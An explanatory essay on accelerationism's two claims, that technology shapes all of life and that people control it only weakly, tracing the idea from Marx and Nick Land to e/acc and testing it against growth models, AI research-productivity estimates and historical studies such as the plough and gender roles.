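# Accelerationism's two main claims, that technology shapes every part of life and that people barely control it, and what they show about AI

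## What is accelerationism, and what are its two main claims?

Accelerationism is a family of views that people should intensify technological and economic change, or that they cannot resist it. The views grew out of Marxism and French philosophy, took shape at an English university in the 1990s, got their name from a hostile critic in 2010 and reached Silicon Valley in the 2020s. Socialists, reactionaries and venture capitalists have held them. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), a post on a philosophy blog, calls accelerationism "a promiscuous term" and remarks that many self-described accelerationists do not seem to know what its claims are.

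Two factual claims recur across the variants of accelerationism. The first is that technology shapes every part of human life, and the second is that people can foresee and steer its effects only weakly. Whether these claims are true does not depend on one's politics. The variants differ a good deal over the second claim.

### From Marx to Silicon Valley

Histories of accelerationism usually start with Karl Marx, who ended an 1848 speech on free trade by declaring himself in favour of it. He argued that free trade breaks up old nationalities, drives the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme, and so "hastens the social revolution", whereas tariffs conserve the existing order. He did not think that free trade made workers better off. The British philosopher Nick Land quotes the speech in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* as Marx's own accelerationist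 fragment.

The second text in the lineage is a passage from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. They ask what a revolutionary should do about the world market. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from it. Deleuze and Guattari ask whether it might be better to go further into it and, in a phrase they borrow from Nietzsche, "accelerate the process". Land writes that they "recommended" this, which is a little strong, because most of the passage consists of questions and they introduce their reason with "perhaps".

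That reason depends on deterritorialization, a word the two men coined for the loosening of people, goods and desires from fixed social arrangements. A farm labourer goes through it when he leaves the lord's land his family has always worked under customary duties and sells his labour in a city for whatever it will fetch. Reterritorialization is the reverse, in which they settle into fixed arrangements again. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism does both. Land explains the idea through feedback. Negative feedback, as in a thermostat, pulls a system back towards a set state, and this corresponds to territorialization. Positive feedback, in which a process's output increases its own further growth, carries the system away from where it was, and this corresponds to deterritorialization. Land calls deterritorialization the only thing accelerationism "has ever really talked about" and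 treats the counter-movement as mere drag.

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. According to the philosopher Vincent Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Land favoured insurrection against capitalism around 1988, but by 1993 he had begun to see capitalism's own technical innovation as more destructive than insurrection, and therefore more interesting. He first presented "Meltdown", his best-known text of the period, at a Warwick conference in May 1994. The next year he and Sadie Plant, another Warwick philosopher, founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed philosophy with science fiction, dance music and the occult. It dissolved in 2003.

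None of these people called themselves accelerationists. Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, established the term in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010), applying it to three French works of the 1970s: *Anti-Oedipus*, Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* and the writings of Jean Baudrillard. Xenogothic places the coinage slightly earlier, among bloggers of the late 2000s, and Noys himself recalls that the early debates took place on blogs. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Noys reads the French authors as replying that one must crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself. Monoskop's *Accelerationism*, a page in an online encyclopedia of the arts and humanities, reproduces his critical summary of this attitude, "the worse the better". Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian, who edited a 2014 anthology of accelerationist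 writing, define the view more sympathetically, as the claim that the radical response to capitalism is to accelerate its "uprooting, alienating, decoding, abstractive tendencies". Their definition does not require anyone's life to get worse first.

By then the word had adherents. In 2013 the left-wing theorists Williams and Srnicek published *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, in which they tried to separate accelerationism's enthusiasm for technology from its enthusiasm for capitalism. Land thought the attempt was hopeless, and within four years he reported with some satisfaction that left accelerationism had dissolved back into traditional socialist politics. The label next appeared in the technology industry, where pseudonymous Twitter users launched "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in 2022, and well-known investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan adopted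 it.

Accelerationism may no longer be a movement. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (November 2025), Noys judged that the passions of the 2010s had faded and that few people now claim the position in debate. He defines accelerationism as a cultural movement that embraces technology in order to break through to a future after capitalism, and by that definition very few accelerationists remain. But he also thinks its questions have outlived it. Large language models have made the replacement of people by machines, and the control of technology, more pressing than they were when the manifestos appeared. Seven months later, Lê wrote that the term had moved into mainstream politics over the same years. Both judgements can be true, because the philosophical movement shrank while the word spread, mostly among people who had read little of the philosophy.

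Four variants are worth telling apart.

Right accelerationism is Land's own version. He identifies the accelerating force with capitalism itself and wants to remove the restraints on it. Since the 2000s he has combined this view with "neo-reactionary" politics, which rejects democracy.

Left accelerationists think people should further develop the technology built under capitalism and use it for goals beyond capitalism. Williams and Srnicek argue that capitalism now holds technology back, producing patent wars and slightly better gadgets instead of the space travel people once expected from it.

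Unconditional accelerationism holds that nobody can direct the process to any political end, so programmes for directing it make no sense. Its adherents call this stance "anti-praxis" ("praxis" is the left's word for political action). In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* (2020), Xenogothic complains that readers keep mistaking anti-praxis for advice to do nothing.

Effective accelerationism favours fast, lightly regulated technological progress, above all in AI. Its supporters expect market competition to produce technical solutions to poverty, war and climate change.

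White supremacists also use the word "accelerationism" for acts of terror that they hope will cause social collapse, but this usage is unrelated to the two claims.

### The two claims

The pairing of the two claims is a reconstruction, since no founding text of accelerationism states them together. Land, whom all later versions draw on or react against, states neither explicitly. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) comes close when it summarizes Land's project as a study of capitalism, artificial intelligence and the resulting "acceleration of inhuman processes and limits for human agency". But this is a magazine's brief summary, and the claims need to be stated more fully before anyone can test them.

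The *pervasiveness claim* is that technology shapes every domain of human life, including family, religion, art and government as well as factories and markets. Technology shapes a domain if it makes a real difference to what happens there, even if it is not the only cause or the strongest one. Land's 2017 essay offers only a slogan for this claim, "the explosion of the world", his phrase for modernity. Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), a blog essay by an adherent of the unconditional variant, states it more fully. It argues that positive feedback begins in the economy and "radiates out across the entirety of social, cultural, political, even ecology strata". On this account, growing production of goods in one place creates trade networks that open markets in another. New techniques lower prices, which draws in more producers and consumers, and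 the techniques also give rise to faster ones. The resulting traffic in people, money and goods then breaks up institutions and beliefs that had looked firm.

The *weak-control claim* is that people can foresee and steer the effects of technology only weakly. It has two parts:

- Foresight is the ability to predict which technologies will arrive, when, and with what effects.
- Steering is deliberately stopping, delaying or redirecting a technology, or governing its use.

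People can predict something without being able to control it, or control it without being able to predict far ahead. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot prevent it, while a driver in fog can steer while seeing only ten metres ahead. Evidence that forecasters do badly therefore does not show that governments cannot stop any technology, and a successful ban does not show that anyone foresaw what the banned technology would have done. The claim is also that people predict and control technology only weakly, so one successful treaty or one good forecast would not refute it, though a long run of them would.

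Land's text strongly supports the claim that people have little power to steer the process that drives modernity, but at best partly supports the claim that they can't foresee where it will go. He writes of this process that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." His argument around the line "events increasingly just happen" is about time, though the line itself sounds like a remark about surprise. Decisions take time, and change leaves less and less of it, so by the time the public begins to discuss a development, it is too late to do anything about it. This could be true even if someone had foreseen the development perfectly. Land also makes predictions himself. He "confidently" dismisses the prospect of left accelerationism gaining momentum, and he calls it inevitable that people will come to see acceleration as a problem.

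Another gap between Land's words and the two claims is that the claims are about technology, while he writes about capital. The difference matters to the reconstruction because a reader who thinks the same machines would develop differently under another economic system can accept both claims about technology and still reject what Land believes about capital. Land would deny that it matters, since he regards any distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration as "wholly artificial".

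The Synthetic Zero essay comes closest to making both claims together, because it moves from the spread of feedback through society to the failure of control. The second step draws on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby built devices called homeostats, each of which keeps changing its internal state until it and its neighbours settle into balance. Four connected homeostats with twenty-five possible states each could settle in a couple of seconds, but a hundred would need far longer than the age of the universe, because the number of combinations rises from about 390,000 (25⁴) to about 10¹⁴⁰ (25¹⁰⁰). The author reasons that society has many more than a hundred parts, so any authority that wants stability must first reduce the variety. It would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money, and obstruct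 new technology.

The arithmetic is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. It concerns how long a system takes to bring every part to rest when all the parts are connected and search for balance by chance. A government that wants to keep one technology off the market does not need its whole society in equilibrium. The essay is also inconsistent about how strong its conclusion is. It calls collective intervention "impossible in the long-run" near the start and "all but impossible" later on, but says only that the suppression of technology that would make control feasible "does not seem very likely". That last phrase is a prediction about what people will probably choose, rather than a claim about what is possible. One reader replied beneath the essay that the eventual end of every arrangement does not settle how well people can manage while it lasts. The author himself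 expects some control to remain, passing from states and large corporations to small firms and, finally, to individuals.

### Which variants accept which claim

The table sets the four variants against the claims. Its entries are interpretations, since hardly any accelerationist has answered the questions in this form.

| Variant | Pervasiveness claim | Weak foresight | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|---|
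| Right (Land) | Accepts | Accepts in part: too little time to think | Accepts: mankind is "not its master" |
| Unconditional | Accepts | Accepts: the system moves towards an unnamed "something" | Accepts for collective action; leaves some room to individuals |
| Left | Accepts, with influence running both ways | Accepts in part: likely ranges, no precise results | Rejects: calls for "maximal mastery" |
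| Effective (e/acc) | Accepts | Mostly rejects: expects good effects | Unclear: opposes regulation, yet holds that the machine "serves us" |

Left accelerationism is the clearest case of accepting the first claim and rejecting the second. Williams and Srnicek hold a strong form of the first claim: they think technical platforms set the basic limits of what people can do and even of what they can believe. Yet they call for "maximal mastery over society and its environment". They grant that "we cannot predict the precise result of our actions", but think it is enough to estimate likely ranges of outcomes and correct course along the way. They also concede that control is weak at present, with politics paralysed while crises gather speed, but deny that it must stay weak. They see an order that nobody controls as a danger to avoid, whereas Land thinks it is already under way.

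Effective accelerationism is harder to place. In a 2023 manifesto that Lê quotes, Andreessen writes of the "techno-capital machine" that "It serves us." This reverses Land's picture, in which the machine uses people as its host. But it doesn't quite imply that people control the machine, since one could hold that markets serve people best when nobody is in charge of them. The clearer disagreement is over foresight, because promising that technologies nobody has yet invented will improve human life means making a sweeping forecast.

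### Determinism, and the step from "is" to "should"

Neither of accelerationism's two main claims amounts to *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it, though critics often classify accelerationism that way. Technology could shape every domain of life while people, laws and markets shaped technology in return. Williams and Srnicek hold this view, writing that changes in technology and changes in society "potentiate and reinforce" each other. People could also have little control over technology because rival firms and states work against each other and accidents accumulate, even if technology had no logic of its own. Determinism requires the further claim that technology would take much the same course whatever people wanted. Land comes close to making this claim, but in his account the whole circuit of commerce and industry follows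 its own logic, and machines are one part of that circuit.

Accelerationist writing also tends to blur the difference between describing a process, predicting where it is heading and recommending that people help it along. Spike Art Magazine, writing about the Warwick collective and its successors, notes that proponents saw the process as desirable, as inevitable and even as having already happened. The three are easier to separate in Marx's speech because it is so short. Marx describes free trade as destructive of the old order, predicts that it will bring on the revolution sooner, and supports it for that reason. His recommendation also depends on the belief that the revolution would be a good thing, which does not follow from the description or the prediction. A factory owner who feared revolution could have accepted both and supported protectionism.

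The two claims are descriptions and predictions, not recommendations. The Synthetic Zero author recognizes this difference and says that his rejection of collective politics does not start from a normative claim. But he ends by demanding "No more reterritorializing reactions", which is a recommendation. Land moves from description to recommendation more quickly. He writes that the point of analysing capitalism "is to do more of it", and gives no separate reason why anyone should want more.

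## Why does Nick Land think technology and capitalism drive themselves?

Land thinks technology and capitalism drive themselves because they form a feedback loop. Commerce pays for industry, industry enlarges commerce, and each round leaves more of both for the next. He thinks that once this loop starts, it needs nobody to push it and leaves people less and less time to stop it. The whole argument takes up a few paragraphs of his 2017 essay. Its weakness is mathematical, because growth can reinforce itself without becoming runaway growth.

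### The governor and the circuit

Land starts with the governor of a steam engine. In James Watt's design, two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the steam valve. When it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again, so the engine stays close to one speed. Land thinks all equilibrium models of complex systems work on this principle of negative feedback.

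He then describes modern history as an engine without its governor, the device that limits its speed. Commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". The cotton trade is one example, though not one he gives. Cheap cloth finds buyers abroad, and the profits pay for more spindles and better engines, which make the cloth cheaper still. The larger trade needs railways and steamships, which open more markets. Land calls the pure form of this process "uncompensated capitalism" and concedes that it has existed only to a degree.

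The third step is that the circuit becomes more autonomous as it closes. An early mill needed a landowner's savings and a millwright's custom-made parts, whereas a later one could pay for its growth from its own profits and buy its machines from other factories. Land treats "autonomy" and "automation" as the same thing, but a firm can finance all its own growth and still employ ten thousand people, and a fully automatic plant can depend on state subsidies. The difference matters for his conclusion that mankind is only the circuit's temporary host. Self-financed growth shows at most that the circuit needs no outside funding, not that it can do without people, who still do most of the inventing and all of the final buying. His claim that the host is temporary is therefore a forecast about machines, and the 2017 essay offers little argument for it.

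The last step in Land's argument is that societies have less and less time to make collective decisions. Suppose a parliament needs five years to understand a technology and pass a law about it. If the technology's power doubles every ten years, it will be 1.4 times as great when the law passes as when the debate began. If it doubles every year, it will be 32 times as great.

But Land's conclusion requires growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, which is a much stronger claim than that growth feeds on itself. If the doubling time stays the same, however short, each parliament faces the same difficulty as the one before and can adapt its procedures. The time for decisions keeps shrinking only if the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

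### Capital as a kind of intelligence

Land had told the same story in 1994 as something close to science fiction. "Meltdown", which appears in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of his early writings, says the circuit escaped its nominal owners in the late nineteenth century. He treats fascism and social democracy as two forms of the same allergic reaction, in which states tried to manage the escaped circuit. He says all such arrangements fell into "irreversible crisis" in the 1980s. Meanwhile, computers were replacing the balanced markets described in textbooks with escalating ones, in which early leads lock in and returns increase with size. Epoch Magazine explains that Land sees trade, empires and laws as increasingly surface effects of this escalation.

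One passage of "Meltdown" has aged well. Land contrasts expert systems, programs that follow rules within a fixed database, with "connectionist" AI, now called neural networks. He expected neural networks to be "explosive and opportunistic" and to escape their makers' theories and predictions. Large language models are neural networks, and their makers often cannot say in advance what a new one will be able to do. Land also expected the rich world's education systems to melt down in the near future and the universities to be taken over from below, but the universities have survived.

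Land set out the theory more soberly in "Teleoplexy", twenty-one numbered notes in Mackay and Avanessian's *#ACCELERATE#* (2014). He borrows from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk the idea that capital is a roundabout way of producing things. A fisherman who spends a week weaving a net gives up fish now for more fish later. Weaving the net is both saving and toolmaking, which is why Land refuses to separate technology from capitalism.

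Land uses the word "teleoplexy" for purpose that has become twisted. People build machines to get goods, but firms that put more of their gains back into machinery tend to outgrow firms that don't. Over time, expanding the machinery becomes the goal of the whole system, whatever anyone wanted from it. Land calls teleoplexy "indistinguishable from intelligence" because of how prices work. A share price contains a forecast. When investors expect profits from a product that does not exist yet, they bid up the firm's shares, and the firm can hire engineers to develop it. By weighing millions of such forecasts against each other, markets do something that resembles thinking. Land expects markets eventually to direct capital into machines that copy and improve themselves and have their own goals, at which point the market's calculations and the machines' thinking would be one process.

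Land's comparison of capitalism to an intelligence has some merit, since economists have long held that prices combine knowledge that no single person has. But natural selection also produces intricate designs without a designer, and few people would call it intelligent. Markets respond to what people will pay for, which ties them to human wants more closely than Land allows. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a Lithuanian article on Land's concept of capital, grants that he follows real tendencies of capitalism but finds internal contradictions that cast doubt on whether capital is detached from human subjects.

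"Teleoplexy" is also more cautious than the essay that came three years later. In 2014, Land treated runaway growth as a hypothesis that evidence could count against. He writes that accelerationism has to track the approach to a singularity, the point at which self-improvement runs away, "whether to confirm or disconfirm" it. He also thinks a state or some other large institution could conceivably stop the process before it gets there.

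### Three curves that start alike

The evidence that would count against this claim depends on the shape of the growth. Let *x* be the size of something that feeds its own growth, such as an economy's output, and let *x* start at 1.

In the simplest case, called exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to its size, dx/dt = kx. Its doubling time is constant, so with k = 0.07 a year, *x* doubles about every ten years.

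In the second case, growth is proportional to the square of size, dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(1 − kt). With the same k, the first doubling takes a little over seven years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. *x* becomes infinite after 1/0.07, or about 14.3 years. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before that date, but Land's argument about time requires this curve.

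A logistic curve, dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K), starts out like the exponential and then levels off at a ceiling K, which is 100 in the table.

| Years | Exponential | Squared | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 3.33 | 1.99 |
| 14 | 2.66 | 50 | 2.62 |
| 60 | 66.7 | infinite since year 14.3 | 40.2 |
| 100 | 1,097 | infinite since year 14.3 | 91.7 |

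After two years the three curves are within about one per cent of each other, and few economic statistics are that accurate. The squared curve soon diverges from the other two, which stay close for much longer. In year 14, an observer would have little chance of detecting a ceiling nearly forty times higher than any value seen so far. A long run of fast growth is therefore weak evidence about where the growth will end.

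Positive feedback can also be weaker than any of these. If growth is proportional to the square root of size, with the same k, the first doubling takes about 12 years, the second 17 and the third 24. The output still adds to the growth, but the percentage rate keeps falling. In the equation dx/dt = kxᵖ, the percentage growth rate falls if the exponent *p* is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises without limit if it is above 1. Land shows that modernity contains positive feedback, but he never argues that the exponent exceeds 1.

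### Population, output and ideas

It may have done so for most of history. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer combined two assumptions. The first is that technology improves faster in a larger population, because more people means more inventors and everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. The second is that before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people instead of making them richer. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the squared equation.

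Kremer's estimates of world population go back to one million BC, and until the 1960s the growth rate rose roughly in step with the population. He also found something like a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, the rising sea cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. By 1500 the largest of these regions had the most advanced technology and Tasmania the least, in the order the theory predicts. The early population figures are rough guesses, and a few jumps, such as the invention of farming, might fit them about as well as a smooth curve. Still, this is the best historical evidence that a circuit like Land's has existed.

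Growth in world population and output stopped accelerating in the later twentieth century. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, in their paper *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In October 2026 there are about 8.3 billion people. Population growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Growth in world output also slowed, on Angus Maddison's estimates, from nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 3 per cent a year over the following decades. In the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier throughout, output per person has grown exponentially since the late nineteenth century, at a fairly steady 2 per cent or so a year.

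Kremer's feedback loop depended on families turning extra food into extra children, and it broke when richer families began to have fewer. Human choices were therefore part of the process, which is evidence against Land's picture of mankind as a mere host. But hardly anyone made those choices in order to slow world growth, so the episode doesn't show that people can steer such a process on purpose.

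New ideas have also become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compares the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers behind it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had to double about every 13 years to keep growth per person steady. Chips are a favourite example of acceleration, yet on these figures their progress was steady only because firms kept adding researchers. Land could fairly answer that profits from chips paid for those researchers, so the hiring is part of the circuit too. But the supply of researchers then limits the circuit, unless something other than people can do research.

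### AI research as the test case

AI might remove that limit. A company that earns more money can buy more computing power, and if computers do research, this adds researchers without anyone having to raise children. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is therefore the best current test of Land's argument. Spike Art Magazine already calls his phrase "auto-sophisticating machine runaway" an accurate description of the present.

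The figures show a rapid change, but they don't show that AI drives its own development. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of work Claude led also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster. The share cannot go above 100 per cent, so its growth has to level off even if AI keeps improving at the same rate.

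In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask a question closer to Land's, whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call such a speed-up a self-sustaining acceleration, and finding one would give a measurable meaning to Land's remark that the circuit appeals to nothing beyond itself.

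Their model has two loops. In one, the existing stock of algorithms makes new improvements easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. The strength of a loop is the product of its links' elasticities, and growth accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, the same threshold as for the exponent *p*.

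The economists rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms, about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is how much research effort each extra point on the index adds. For the product to exceed 1, this third factor must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, so each point must make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

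The third factor is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if that whole gain came after early 2025, productivity rose by only 9 per cent a point, well short of the 15 per cent threshold. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. The economists conclude that AI progress is not currently accelerating by itself.

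Cunningham and colleagues' result could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that even a true gain on engineers' tasks would overstate the gain in research, which also needs computing power for experiments. That would put the real figure below 9 per cent. But the threshold may be too high as well. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate of one stage of training, and they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. If that number is used in their formula and nothing else is changed, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9. The safest reading is that the loop is within a small multiple of the strength it would need, but the data are too poor to show whether it has reached the threshold.

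Better evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of decisions about AI research, its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

Crossing the line would not settle the matter either, because elasticities change. Suppose training a model involves two steps whose costs add up, and AI can speed up only one of them. As that step becomes almost free, the other accounts for nearly the whole cost, and progress stalls until AI can improve it too. The economists call this a "growth spurt", and its graph would look like the logistic curve. They also think AI may improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimizing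 code, while most work outside the laboratory changes much more slowly.

The model also includes the loop Land described. More capable AI raises revenue, revenue buys chips and data, and these make AI more capable. The economists say it is self-evident that this is already happening within single firms, but nobody has yet estimated whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate the whole economy. They expect it to work more slowly than the loop inside the laboratory.

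### The stabilisers Land leaves out

Another objection concerns reterritorialization, Deleuze and Guattari's term for how capitalism ties people down in new ways as it loosens their old ties. A labourer who leaves the farm becomes tied to factory shifts and a rented room, and the state adds schools, police and pensions. Mark Fisher, a cultural critic who had belonged to Land's collective at Warwick, argued in his 2012 talk "Terminator vs Avatar" that Land leaves out these new ties, and with them the most important part of Deleuze and Guattari's account of how capitalism works. Fisher thought capitalism could never shed its human face, because it would stop being capitalism without the arrangements that contain it. Lê and the American critic Steven Shaviro have made much the same objection.

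Land accepts that stabilisers exist, and "Teleoplexy" lists many, from central banking to the balance of power between states. But he calls them secondary, because there must be an engine before there can be a governor to limit its speed. He says people notice the stabilisers first because those who benefit from stability are already established and able to speak for it. According to an essay in e-flux, an online art journal, he regards politics and morality simply as a blockage to the process. He would therefore probably answer Fisher that the fixing is real but temporary, since each new arrangement holds only until the circuit outgrows it. He thought this had begun to happen to the managed economies in the 1980s.

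A restraint is not temporary just because it comes second, however. A steam engine that loses its governor speeds up only until friction and the load hold it back or it shakes itself to pieces. Land partly admits this when he writes that explosions can be "durably sustained" only in "the most radically anomalous cases". He therefore needs a reason to think that modernity is one of those cases, and the record of growth since the 1960s does not provide one.

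Some institutions that stabilise capitalism also help drive it. Investors lend money for thirty years because they expect courts to enforce the contract and central banks to stop bank runs. Removing these institutions to speed capitalism up would probably reduce investment.

The reply also doesn't say when the stabilisers will fail. The crisis that Land called irreversible is now some forty years old, and governments in many rich countries still spend around two-fifths of national income. If he can say that every surviving stabiliser just hasn't failed yet, no evidence could count against him. AI research is a fairer test of his claim. If it passed the threshold with no extra staff or chips, the growth would no longer depend on much of what now holds it back. It would still need data centres, though, and in the first three months of 2026 local opposition led to the cancellation of at least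 20 in the United States.

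## Does technology shape every domain of life?

Historians can check how far technology has spread through human life without deciding whether Land's circuit exists. But the pervasiveness claim has three readings, and people who argue about it often slide from one to another:

- *Reach*: technology makes a real difference in every domain of life.
- *Weight*: technology is the main cause of change in those domains.
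- *One-way influence*: technology changes society, but society does not change technology.

The contraceptive pill shows how reach, weight and one-way influence differ. The pill had reach because it affected when people married and had children. It would have weight if it changed family life more than wages, schooling, divorce law and the decline of churchgoing did. Its influence would be one-way if chemistry alone had produced it, but the campaigner Margaret Sanger pressed for the pill, and the heiress Katharine McCormick paid for much of the research.

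Williams and Srnicek's accelerationism doesn't require technology to shape people without people shaping it in return. Land's requires something close to that, because mankind can be a mere "host" only if what people want has little effect on how machines develop.

It is hard to name a domain of life that technology hasn't affected. Photography changed painting, the telegraph changed diplomacy, and printed pamphlets helped spread the Reformation. But law, religion and climate also make a difference nearly everywhere, so this doesn't set technology apart. And if clothing and writing count as technology, the claim that it shapes every domain is close to trivial.

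### What the mill gives you

Marx gave the classic statement of the stronger readings in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. The economist Heilbroner (1967) made the best case for this view in *Do Machines Make History?*. He set aside politics, war and culture and asked only how technology affects the social and economic order.

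His argument starts from the workforce. Late medieval milling and weaving needed craftsmen, who could work at home or in a small workshop and largely choose their hours. Steam-driven machinery needed less skilled workers, who came to one building and worked while the engine ran. The machinery also changed how work was supervised, because a master could oversee two apprentices himself, but a factory with five hundred workers needed foremen, managers and written rules. So anyone who knows which machines a society uses can predict a good deal about its workplaces.

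Heilbroner then tested Marx's remark against the Soviet Union, which had much the same machines as the United States but no capitalists. He concluded that Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. The comparison is useful because it holds technology roughly constant while the politics varies. Both countries had factory discipline, but only one had private ownership, which suggests that technology strongly affects how people organize work and has much less effect on who owns the factory. He similarly predicted that computers would bring technicians and bureaucrats under capitalists and commissars alike.

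He also warned against crediting machines with social changes too quickly. Engineers liked to say that the typewriter brought women into offices, but Japan had women office workers while hardly using typewriters. He settled on "soft determinism", a phrase he took from the philosopher William James, to describe technology as a mediating factor, "both acted upon by and acting on the body of society". He thus defended the claim that technology matters in production, but gave up the claim that influence runs only from technology to society.

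In *Marx and the Machine*, the sociologist MacKenzie (1984) distinguished more sharply between the claim that technology strongly influences society and the claim that the influence runs only one way, and doubted that Marx believed the second. In *Capital*, Marx argued that social relations shaped the machinery of the industrial revolution, which is nearly the reverse of his line about mills. That line is also historically inaccurate. MacKenzie cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, who found that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because dues were easier to collect at a central water-mill.

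### Engines of growth

Economists have a narrower idea that explains how one invention can spread through a whole economy. In their 1995 paper on "engines of growth", Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg called a technology *general-purpose* if many industries use it, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes invention more productive in those industries. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors qualify.

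The third property matters most. A cheaper chip makes it worth designing a hearing aid around the chip, and sales of hearing aids then help to pay for better chips, which make other products possible. This is a feedback loop of the kind Land describes, but Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that the technology arrives too slowly, which he would not welcome. Chip makers don't collect the whole benefit that their chips bring to the makers of hearing aids, and the makers of hearing aids don't collect the benefit that their orders bring to every other user of chips, so both invest less than would be worthwhile for everyone together. An outside buyer can make up the shortfall, as the American military and space programmes did in the early 1960s, when they bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made.

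General-purpose technologies also do not show that technology in general spreads everywhere, since wide use is part of their definition. Most inventions stay close to the field they started in. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted only about two dozen such technologies in ten thousand years.

### Ploughs and the place of women

Beliefs with no obvious connection to machines are a harder test of whether technology shapes every domain of life. In 1970 the Danish economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had shaped ideas about women. Ploughing takes strength in the arms and back, either to pull the plough or to control the animal pulling it. It also leaves less weeding, which women and children usually did, and is harder than hoeing to do while minding a child. Where farmers ploughed, men took over the fields and women worked in and around the house.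 On Boserup's account, people came to see this arrangement as natural, and still did after they had stopped farming.

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested her idea in two stages. The first used a database of 1,265 pre-industrial societies that rates women's part in farm work from 1 (only men farm) to 5 (only women farm). Among the 660 societies with usable records, it found that those with the plough scored 0.88 lower, after allowing for climate, farmland, livestock, settlement size and political complexity. The average score was about 3, so this is roughly the difference between equal shares and men doing appreciably more.

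For the second stage, they matched 7,612 present-day languages to those societies and used a population map to estimate how many people in each country or district descend from plough users. Where more people do, fewer women have jobs, own firms or hold political office, and more people agree that men have a better right to a job when jobs are scarce. Around the year 2000, 3.6 per cent of Icelanders and 99.6 per cent of Egyptians agreed with that statement.

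Societies that already kept women at home may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used soil and climate to test whether the plough itself had an effect. Ploughing helps much more with wheat, barley and rye than with sorghum and millet, and a society's views of women don't affect which of these crops its land can grow. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye predicts both past use of the plough and less equal views of women today. The economists also found that, among children of immigrants to Europe and the United States, those with a heritage of ploughing held less equal views than others who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets.

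The main statistical worry is that neighbouring societies resemble each other in many ways at once. Ploughs were common in Europe and rare in sub-Saharan Africa, but these regions also differ in many other ways, such as religion, disease and colonial history. Hundreds of societies may therefore amount to far fewer independent cases. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argue that this problem makes many studies linking the distant past to the present look more certain than they are. The slides *Understanding persistence* (2020) show 25 such results, including the one on ploughs, after adding controls for world region and other geographic patterns. Some shrink to a quarter of their original size or less. The plough study's comparisons within single districts partly address the worry, because they do not compare Europe with Africa. Its comparison of immigrants'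 children addresses less of it, because their parents came from those same regions.

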